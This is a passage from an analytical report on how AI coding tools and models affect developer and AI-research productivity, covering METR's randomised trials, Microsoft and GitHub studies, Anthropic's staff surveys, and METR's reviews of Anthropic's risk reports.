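The harm to Anthropic was limited, however. The trial used GPT-4o, from its rival OpenAI, so the result did not show Claude performing badly. A warning about overreliance also suits a company with a reputation for caution. In its post about the trial, Anthropic mentions learning modes in its own products and repeats its earlier estimate that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%. That figure comes from an observational study of conversations with Claude, and publishing an unwelcome trial does not make it more reliable. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work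 people already know how to do while slowing the learning of new skills, which is plausible but needs its own test.

Shen and Tamkin's trial does not prove that AI generally harms learning. Participants took the quiz immediately after the task and were not tested again weeks later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later scores on work done without AI, though it also reports harm across other trials with 1,222 participants. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked the assistant for explanations scored better, but participants chose how to use it, so the more motivated learners may have asked better questions.

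### Why the estimates differ

Microsoft employees took part in the work that produced the 55.8% figure, the 26% figure and the finding of no significant change, so the differences between these results must come largely from the trials' designs, not their sponsor. A commercial interest could still have pushed all three results upwards.

The measured gain depends heavily on the choice of task. A small web server is a familiar exercise with a clear finish, which favors a tool that writes standard code. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), a review, reports that controlled experiments have produced the largest productivity effects. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, notes that studies of broader populations have all found smaller gains than GitHub's. But it also describes a laboratory study by the consulting firm McKinsey that found savings similar to GitHub's among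 McKinsey's own developers. A set task can therefore produce a large measured gain even when the company running the trial doesn't make the tool.

Experience also matters, though its effect is less consistent. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, and Peng and colleagues found the same tendency, just short of statistical significance. Google found hints of the opposite. In a trial run outside the companies, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI on projects they knew well. Labels such as "junior" also need checking. Anthropic described its participants, who were new to the library, as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years.

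Percentages can also mislead because a saving in time amounts to a larger percentage gain in output per hour. GitHub's 55.8% time saving means working 2.3 times as fast, while Google's 21% saving means producing about 27% more per hour. Google's estimate is therefore close to the 26% rise in pull requests, and GitHub's is even further from both than the headline percentages suggest. Coding is also only part of a developer's week, so the effect on weekly output may be much smaller than the effect on a single task.

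Gains are smaller when researchers measure finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, analysed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They linked successive generations of AI tools to cumulative increases of 40%, 140% and 180% in commits, which are saved changes to code. The gains were much smaller for software releases. In four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. They attribute this to the remaining human work, such as deciding what to build and checking it, which becomes the bottleneck when code is easy to produce. A vendor can therefore truthfully report a much larger gain by counting commits than by counting releases.

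### Microsoft's 2026 study of coding agents

Apart from Anthropic's, there seem to be few randomised productivity trials by AI developers from 2026. One difficulty is that people don't want to be in a control group without AI. Microsoft ended its Copilot experiment early in 2023 because control participants wanted access, and METR (2026) reports that developers have declined to join its newer study because they don't want to work without AI. Companies have also published weaker evidence. OpenAI's *1Password increases engineering productivity 21% with Codex* (2026) is a customer story that promotes the company's coding agent, and its 20.9% figure does not come from a randomised trial.

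Murphy-Hill and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, tracked engineers who adopted coding agents in early January 2026. They used the output of colleagues who never used the tools to predict what the adopters would have produced without them. Over nearly four months, adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis with a false adoption date in October 2025, which suggests that the adopters were not already pulling ahead. But this check cannot rule out that people adopted agents just when they had a lot of code to write. The researchers also left open whether the extra code was good.

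Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared two agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The result favoured Microsoft's own product, although public comparisons at the time generally favoured Claude Code. The researchers acknowledged that their employer sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and that this may have shaped their work. They suggested that the difference arose because engineers use the two tools for different jobs, or because Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's way of working better. Microsoft had given Claude Code only to certain divisions and individuals, so the two groups of users may also have differed from the start. Microsoft controlled the licences, so it could have made a much fairer comparison by assigning the tools at random.

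## METR's trial with open-source developers and its follow-up

GitHub and Google timed programmers on artificial tasks, while Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which programmers can increase by splitting their work into smaller pieces. In 2025, METR, which has no coding tool to sell, tried to avoid both problems by timing experienced programmers on work they already planned to do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that the programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI. METR repeated the experiment later that year with better tools, but then announced that it could not rely on the data.

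### Assigning tasks instead of people

Sixteen programmers took part, all regular contributors to open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years and made about 1,500 changes to the code. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines, and had strict standards for new contributions. METR recruited participants through its professional networks, online forums and GitHub, and paid them $150 an hour.

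Each programmer listed real work that needed doing, such as bugs to fix or features to add, preferably in pieces of two hours or less, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether to allow AI. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any AI tool or none. Otherwise, they could use search engines but not generative AI. Most participants used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR supplied Cursor subscriptions and basic training.

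Randomly assigning tasks rather than people suits a small trial. Every programmer worked both with and without AI, and METR compared 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. If METR had instead split the programmers into two groups of eight, one unusually fast person could have skewed the result. The programmers also defined their tasks before random assignment, so splitting work into smaller pieces afterwards could not make AI look better. The design's weakness is that programmers knew in advance which tasks forbade AI and could choose to do those when they were most alert, a possibility METR could not rule out.

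Participants logged their active working time on each task, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review, and usually recorded their screens. METR didn't pay a bonus for speed because a bonus might have encouraged people to lower their standards.

### How METR reached the 19% figure

Some tasks took minutes and others many hours, so METR estimated the proportional change in time with a regression on logarithms:

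log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + ε

AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The forecast serves as a measure of difficulty, and the assignment could not have influenced it because participants made their forecasts before the coin flip. METR's estimate of β was about 0.17, and e^0.17 is about 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

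A simple comparison of average times shows a 34% slowdown, but by chance the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. METR's headline figure adjusts for difficulty and is much smaller. Its confidence interval barely excludes zero and implies a p-value of about 0.03, which passes the usual 5% threshold but not the stricter 0.5% threshold that some methodologists recommend for new discoveries.

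Becker and colleagues checked the programmers' own time logs against the length of their screen recordings. For the same tasks, the recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and the logs gave 24%. Reviewers had not reviewed 27 of the tasks by the end of the study, so METR had filled in an average review time for them. Extreme assumptions about those reviews moved the estimated slowdown from 19% only to 14% or 23%. Programmers used AI in only three of 54 recorded tasks that forbade it. In about 16% of the recorded tasks that allowed AI, the programmer never prompted a model, so the 19% measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, not of using it every time.

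### What the programmers believed

Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had done so by 20%. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

After the trial, the programmers' estimate of how AI had affected their speed differed from the measured result by about 40 percentage points. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of the confidence interval, they overestimated the benefit by 22 points. The measured slowdown came from the times they logged themselves for each task, yet they still believed AI had saved them time.

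The developers could tell a long task from a short one, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI changed the length of a task, which is much harder to observe because nobody does the same task with and without it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which people could easily mistake for speed, though others noticed no difference. In a sample of 74 recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking AI output and sitting idle.

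This misjudgment also helps explain how an optional tool could slow anyone down. A programmer who realised that AI was making the work take longer could have stopped using it, unless the reduced effort was worth the delay. After the study, 69% of participants kept using Cursor.

Surveys of AI's effect on productivity also ask people to compare their work with work they never did. METR's trial shows that their answers can be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. The trial's gap between estimated and measured effects can't be used to correct other surveys, because it came from 16 people using early-2025 tools and may be much larger or smaller elsewhere. In its May survey report, METR (2026) said it knew of no other study that had collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

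### Objections and replies

METR tested only 16 people, so the 246 tasks make the estimate more precise for those programmers but provide little evidence about how others would have done. An outside reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates how much the results would vary if researchers ran many such trials. It puts the probability that AI slowed programmers down on average, across such trials, at between 66% and 79%. Under one set of assumptions, a repeat could plausibly find that AI made programmers anywhere from 2.4 times faster to 2.8 times slower.

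Most of that wide range comes from the reanalysis's assumptions. A single trial cannot show how much results differ between trials, so the reanalysis borrows that figure from collections of medical and economic experiments. The width of the range is a good reason not to generalise from METR's result, but the reanalysis lowers the estimate for the 16 programmers by only one or two points.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, suggested that the participants were still learning to use them. More than half had never used Cursor before, and the one participant with over 50 hours of Cursor experience had worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that some earlier studies had found gains among people with no more experience of their tools than these participants had. Over 90% of participants had also prompted language models before, which outside reviewers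 had considered the important skill. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial could not test this.

Becker and colleagues found little sign of learning in their data. The slowdown was similar when they left out each person's first eight tasks with AI. After publication, a second programmer told METR that they too had used Cursor for more than 100 hours and had misreported this. This person had been slower with AI, and including them in the most experienced group reduced its apparent gain from about 25% to roughly zero. METR added a note to the paper explaining this. Two people are too few to settle the question, but the correction largely removed the best evidence for a learning curve.

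METR largely agreed with a third objection, that the participants knew their code unusually well. It had chosen such people because earlier research had mostly overlooked them. The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of task, and programmers complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of their projects. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. METR expected that AI could bring large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code, so the result does not contradict GitHub's trial, in which programmers built a small web server from scratch. Willison also found familiarity the most striking factor.

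METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. It found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the rest. It warned that the trial was too small to test the explanations separately, so they are best read as hypotheses.

Critics could also say that the models would soon be out of date. METR conceded this in the paper. Its table of conclusions that readers should not draw includes the claim that AI would still slow the same programmers down in the near future. METR already had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution on some of these projects, though the model left out tests and documentation.

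### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers returned, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. The 57 participants worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR again assigned each task at random, but cut the pay to $50 an hour.

| Trial | Programmers | Pay per hour | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
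|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

*Results of METR's two trials. A negative figure means that tasks took less time with AI.*

Neither later result is statistically significant. The change from +19% to −18% is clearer, at a little over two standard errors, but the two groups differ because six of the original 16 programmers did not return.

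*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) described the follow-up's data as an unreliable signal of AI's effect on programmers' productivity. The first problem was recruitment. By late 2025 many programmers used agents, and more of them refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected the largest gains.

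In surveys, 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on five of them and by 80% on the other five, an average saving of 42.5%. If the programmer submits only the first five, the trial will tend to find a saving of 5%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it cannot correct for tasks that participants never submitted.

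Some participants also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks in that condition. This undermines the randomisation, because if people mostly abandon the longest tasks, the remaining tasks make work without AI look quicker than it is.

The time logs also became less reliable. A programmer can start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. Logging the same hour under both tasks makes AI look slower than it is, while leaving out the waiting time may make it look faster. METR also heard that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, so the recorded times were not always for comparable work.

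METR concluded that AI had probably sped programmers up more than its figures showed, but that the data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Based on interviews and surveys, it attributed the missing people and tasks mainly to higher expectations of AI. METR's two-thirds pay cut probably contributed too, and it made the problem harder to interpret.

The tasks that people withheld from METR's second trial were probably ones with above-average gains from AI, though nobody knows how far above. Participants in the first trial misjudged AI's average effect, so programmers' reluctance to work without it may be poor evidence that it helps them. But those participants had some idea of where AI would help most, since there was no slowdown on the tasks where they forecast a time saving of at least a third.

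### What others did with the data

METR released the datasets from both trials. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses data from the second to estimate a time saving of 6% across all 57 programmers. The saving was 12% on tasks that participants had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This fits METR's suspicion about the missing tasks, although TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after finding that a higher cutoff produced a larger difference.

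TFD, a blogger, then roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half of the relevant work was missing and resembled the high end of what the trial had observed. This gave a time saving of about 20%. Half of the weight in this estimate is on the programmer with the largest estimated gain, 25%, and TFD deliberately leaned towards high values and gave no margin of error. The true figure could still be higher, because cutting a task from 20 hours to two is a far larger gain than any TFD used.

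Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure covers only ten returning programmers, its confidence interval includes a slowdown, and the posts left out METR's warning. METR's own *Progress Report* (2026) was also less careful than its original announcement. It describes the new data as suggesting that recent models cause "material acceleration", before explaining that the method is now unreliable. The raw figures alone do not support that phrase, which depends on METR's argument about the missing tasks.

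### Why outsiders could check the work

METR tested products that anyone could buy, so it did not need an AI company's permission to run either trial or publish the results. Google's trial tested internal tools that outsiders could not use. TFD used METR's open data to calculate figures that METR had not published, and METR's paper includes its regression, instructions to participants and alternative estimates. Most participants let METR name their projects. One of them, Domenic Denicola, wrote publicly about completing 17 tasks in the trial for jsdom, a project that imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript.

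METR's candour is also some evidence of its credibility. In February 2026 it could have announced an 18% speed-up, following its earlier finding of a 19% slowdown, but it reported instead that the experiment had failed in its main purpose. The slowdown did not obviously suit METR either, because it studies whether AI could greatly accelerate AI research, and a finding that AI delayed skilled programmers made that prospect look more distant. However, surprising results attract attention, and openness cannot make up for a sample of 16 developers or for tasks that never entered the trial.

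METR's later work inside an AI company shows more clearly why using public products matters. In 2026 METR assessed whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions, but outsiders cannot reanalyse the redacted evidence as TFD did the trial data.

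### METR's productivity research since the trials

The 2025 slowdown no longer describes current tools, because it came from early-2025 models that newer ones have long surpassed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Independent evidence from workplaces supports this. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies and found that both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity. With agents, however, colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for more revisions, so output rose by less.

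METR listed several alternatives when it announced that its method had failed. It could run shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, give everyone the same fixed task, or assign each person to work with or without AI throughout. The last option would stop people from holding back particular tasks but make recruitment even harder. METR also planned to use surveys, tests of agents working alone, and records of how programmers use AI. It had already published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, intended to set an upper bound on the gains from AI.

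In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three versions of the question. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or may have overcorrected. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may not be representative.

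Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends eight hours a day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents, so the same work now takes six hours, an uplift of 33%. The engineer uses the two spare hours to write four more pull requests. The day's eight pull requests and four documents would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If the value of the work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

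A trial's result can therefore depend on whether it measures the tasks people did before AI or the ones they do now. The difference grows as AI makes some work very quick. A researcher might spend an hour building a dashboard that would once have taken a week, and truthfully report the time saved, even though they would never have made it without AI.

In July 2026, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He said that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

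METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, reports a pilot of the fixed-task design. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a script for fine-tuning, or further training, an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The shared assignment prevented participants from holding back the tasks on which AI would help most, and nobody had a reason to refuse, since everyone had AI. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it measured only the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published another randomised comparison with people working without AI.

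## Staff surveys inside Anthropic and outside reviews of them

METR could run its fixed-task pilot because it had access to both models it compared. Outsiders rarely have access to the models AI companies use internally before release, so they cannot easily measure how much those models speed up AI research. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal this effect and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

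Anthropic has studied its models' effect on its own research by counting lines of code, having the models rate how much of the work they lead, and asking its employees. It does not appear to have published a randomised trial of that effect. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and held 53 long interviews to learn how AI was changing their jobs. Six months later, it used a much smaller survey to help judge whether a model was dangerous.

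### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* considers whether Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, could automate research and development. A model that could do nearly everything human researchers do might greatly accelerate progress in AI and other fields, and Anthropic treats this as one of its main catastrophic risks. The company focused on AI research because it understands that field best and expected automation there to give early warning of automation elsewhere.

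Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave a clear answer about whether its models could match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set, which involved improving machine-learning code and training small models. It scored 0.613 on another set, based on scaled-down versions of research projects. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, but a score above 0.6 did not prove equivalence, so the test was no longer useful. Anthropic also estimated, with low confidence, that its models had improved at a fairly steady pace over the previous year.

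The finding therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model). Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, so this time Anthropic included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Some of the experience respondents described was with versions of Opus 4.6 that preceded the final one.

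Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff surveyed believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks alone and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

Five of the 16 had originally given a different answer to the replacement question. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Checking for misreadings is reasonable, but Anthropic checked only the answers that implied a higher risk. An employee who underrated the model because they misread the question would have kept their original answer.

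### What METR accepted and what it doubted

In a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR saw an unredacted copy of the report and internal evidence about Claude Opus 4. In March 2026, it began a similar review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report.

Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement containing the survey questions, follow-up details, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring of the pace of progress. It also sent an analysis of how staff used the model, benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes. METR could also draw on material from another recent review, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

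METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because there was no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field after months of public use. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it published its conclusion in February.

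METR's most damaging criticism was that the lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%, yet a 40% chance would be hard to reconcile with a "very low" risk.

The survey's wording could also have nudged staff towards low answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey whose title and opening line stated that it would help to rule the next risk level in or out. The table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the framing a minor problem, along with the small sample. METR also warned that the follow-up messages could have pressured employees. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but Anthropic had given it only summaries of the conversations.

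METR found an error in the headline result. One of the five employees Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them with those who had said no. The accurate result was fifteen employees who put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one who did not directly answer. METR published a second version of its review that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but recommended that readers use the original.

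METR also questioned Anthropic's reasoning, because ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration. AI could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted an explicit argument for this. It suggested uplift trials in several fields could provide some of the evidence.

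For future surveys, METR asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and either an option for probabilities below 1% or a free choice of percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe how long respondents had used the model and to track measures that do not depend on opinion, such as algorithmic efficiency (how much computing power a given result takes).

### Reviewing evidence and running a trial

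A reviewer works with evidence that a company has already collected and chosen to share. METR found out about the miscounted answer because Anthropic disclosed it. METR could criticise the 50% option but could not recover the probabilities that staff would have given on a finer scale. In a trial, the investigators choose the tasks, assign the conditions and measure the outcome, so the result can contradict everyone's expectations.

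Reviews can still reveal things that trials cannot, such as that Anthropic was trying to rule out the wrong thing, or that its summary differed from the underlying answers. A reviewer can also compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

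METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, did not request an outside review of the August report, though it had the power to, as Zvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

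METR has also done work that falls between a review and a trial. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) ran a task on the model and also relied on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. In its larger assessment of the company between August and October 2026, METR's staff spent eleven weeks working with internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Brinsa, the staff did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models.

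| METR's work in 2026 | Source of the evidence | Random assignment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February risk report | Mostly Anthropic, with METR's own tests | No | Very low risk, but inadequate evidence in the report |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research | Anthropic's data and METR's interviews | No | Models improving about twice as fast as before |
| Fixed-task pilot | METR's own experiment | Yes | 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 |

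*Three ways in which METR has studied the effect of AI on AI research.*

### From a doubling to a factor of twelve

Employees' estimates of their own productivity have risen sharply since late 2025, although the surveys differ too much to form a trend.

| Model | Respondents | Self-reported speed or output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 technical staff | Median 2 times, range 1.3 to 8 times |
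| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Median about 4 times |
| Most capable internal model, October 2026 | Staff voting in Slack polls | Average about 12 times |

*Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helped them, compared with working without it. Questions and respondents varied.*

Anthropic described the Opus 4.6 estimates as more modest than those of earlier heavy users, but the median was the same as for Opus 4.5. Hjalmar Wijk, an AI researcher whose comments wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong, suspected that the Opus 4.5 figures were inflated. He noted that, if accurate, they would mean even the most aggressive forecasts had underestimated AI progress.

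The Mythos Preview figure comes from a staff poll described in State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026). In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. It asks Anthropic to explain what the figure means and whether the company believes it. If the survey mostly captured a general impression, Anthropic should say so.

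People can truthfully report a large gain in their own work while the company moves only a little faster. Suppose preparing experiments takes half of a project's time and waiting for training runs takes the other half. If AI makes the preparation four times as fast, the project finishes 1.6 times as fast, because 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6. The project gets no further speedup unless researchers find other useful work to do during the wait.

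METR's assessment of Anthropic tried to measure company-wide progress. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025.

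METR gave little weight to the twelvefold figure from Slack, where staff had voted with emoji. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought staff had put little thought into their votes. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

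### Code counts and ratings by Claude

Anthropic also has figures that do not depend on employees' impressions, such as the eightfold rise in merged code that METR's Kwa used to estimate researchers' output. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If those models tend to credit Claude with work that people directed, the estimate would overstate Claude's share. An outside group could test for this bias by having people rate a sample of the same work.

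Even if accurate, the 26% figure would not measure uplift. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and left the rest unchanged, people would finish it at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time and some of the work might not have been worth doing without AI.

Anthropic has also tried to test research judgment by comparing Claude's proposed next step with what the researcher had done at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This test is closer to a controlled comparison than a survey is, but difficult moments are not typical of research, and the test does not measure how much Claude's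 advice would speed up a project.

### Does the company have no better option?

Staff surveys have no comparison group working without AI, so employees have to estimate how long their work would have taken without it. METR's trial found that experienced programmers could be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Employees who own shares also have a financial interest in their answers, because high productivity makes the company look valuable, while a finding that a model can replace a researcher could bring costly restrictions. In Anthropic's February survey, employees reported large productivity gains, but the survey did not find that a model could replace a researcher. Honest answers could also produce this pattern, because a useful assistant may be far from able to replace anyone.

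Anthropic's best defence is that outsiders could not have done the survey. They do not have the unreleased models or colleagues who have used them on real research for weeks, and a trial that takes months would end after the release decision. Surveys are also cheap. METR, reporting on its own survey of technical workers, called surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, able to address some questions that researchers could not otherwise study.

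This defence explains why outsiders cannot run the experiment, but not why Anthropic has not published one. The company has the models and the staff, and Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 programmers shows that it can run a preregistered trial. It could copy METR's fixed-task design to compare a new model with its predecessor. If the 16 people in the February survey had each spent eight hours on such a task, their work would have taken 16 person-days, plus the time needed to design and check the task. A useful trial would need more people, and withholding the best model from some of them for longer periods would slow their work, which matters to a company competing with its rivals.

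A short trial would cover only work with a clear measure of success, but whether AI can replace researchers increasingly depends on other work. Kinniment and colleagues, who found in November 2026 that such abilities were getting harder to measure, included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests of AI models. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Expert opinion will therefore remain part of the evidence, but the company need not collect it itself. Redwood Research proposed that an outside group interview employees, managers and executives, and ask the same questions at every AI company. Such a group could correct the loaded wording and add the missing answer options, but employees would still have to guess how long their work would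 have taken without AI.

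## Access to models and control over publication

Anthropic could survey its staff about models before their release because it controlled access to them. Every developer controls access to its own unreleased models, so it decides which uplift trials outsiders can run on them. The contracts that grant access may also give the developer some control over what those outsiders publish.

### Four levels of access

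A trial of the public model shows what an ordinary customer could do with it, while a trial of a version without safeguards shows the most the model can do. Access to an unreleased model lets experimenters run a trial while the company can still change its plans. Internal records, such as test results and staff surveys, let outsiders check a company's public statements against its evidence.

| Access | Developer-run studies | Independent studies |
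|---|---|---|
| Public model, with safeguards | OpenAI's students with GPT-4; Anthropic's trial of learning to code | RAND; Scale AI and SecureBio; METR's productivity trials |
| Safeguards-off version | OpenAI's experts with GPT-4; Anthropic's planning trials | Active Site |
| Unreleased model or tool | Anthropic's planning trials; GitHub's Copilot trial; Google's code editor | None |
| Internal records | Anthropic's staff surveys, which were not trials | None, though METR has reviewed such records |

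*Access in the main studies. Anthropic's planning trials used models that were both unreleased and without safeguards.*

METR lost little by using public models in its productivity trials, because it wanted to know how programmers worked with tools they could buy. Using public models is a greater limitation in biology. Scale AI and SecureBio tested novices on models with ordinary safeguards, so their trial could not establish how much the same models would have helped without safeguards. Active Site had models with safeguards turned off, but it received new ones only as the companies released them.

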